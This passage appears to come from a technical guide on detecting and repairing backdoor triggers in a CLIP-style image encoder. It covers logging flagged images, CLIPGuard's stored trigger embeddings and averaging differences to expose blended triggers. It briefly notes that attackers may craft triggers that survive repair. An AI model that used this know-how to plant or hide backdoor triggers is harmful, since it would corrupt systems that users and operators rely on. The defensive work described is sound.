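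Repair changes the scores of clean images too, so the second check needs its own threshold, set on clean images repaired the same way. An attacker who knows the rule would try to make triggers that score in the repair range and survive the repair. If many refused images share one label, the operator can temporarily refuse every image with that label and a p-value of 5% or lower.

### What to record

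For each flagged image, the system should keep:

- the original file, before any resizing or compression, which could destroy the trigger
- the score, the p-value, both thresholds and the version of the encoder
- the label before and after repair, the route taken and any reviewer's verdict
- the embedding of the whole image, and the position, pixels and embedding of each region that the repair removed
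- the time and the account or address that sent the image

CLIPGuard uses such a record to recognise repeated triggers. It stores the embeddings of the regions it has painted over, compares each new segment with them by cosine similarity, and skips the trial repair if it finds a match. It also updates a stored embedding $u$ with each new segment $v$ by setting $u\leftarrow\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v$. With $\lambda=0.9$, each update moves $u$ a tenth of the way to $v$. If the system mistakenly painted over a goldfish and stored its embedding, it would treat later goldfish as triggers. An operator should therefore add a region to the record only after a reviewer confirms it is a trigger or after it appears in several unrelated pictures with the same wrong label.

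A trigger that covers the whole image leaves no separate region to store. The operator can instead look for flagged images that show different things but have very similar embeddings. Subtracting each repaired image from its original and averaging the differences over all flagged images with the same label may also help. Averaging 100 differences shrinks unrelated detail to about a tenth of its strength but leaves a fixed blended pattern at full strength. Averaging would not expose a warping or sample-specific trigger, which changes each image differently.

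A confirmed repeat is strong evidence that the encoder has a backdoor, and the operator should then replace or repair it. The stored images are useful for repair, since Guan and colleagues designed their method to work with a mixture of clean and triggered images collected at test time, without a verified clean set.
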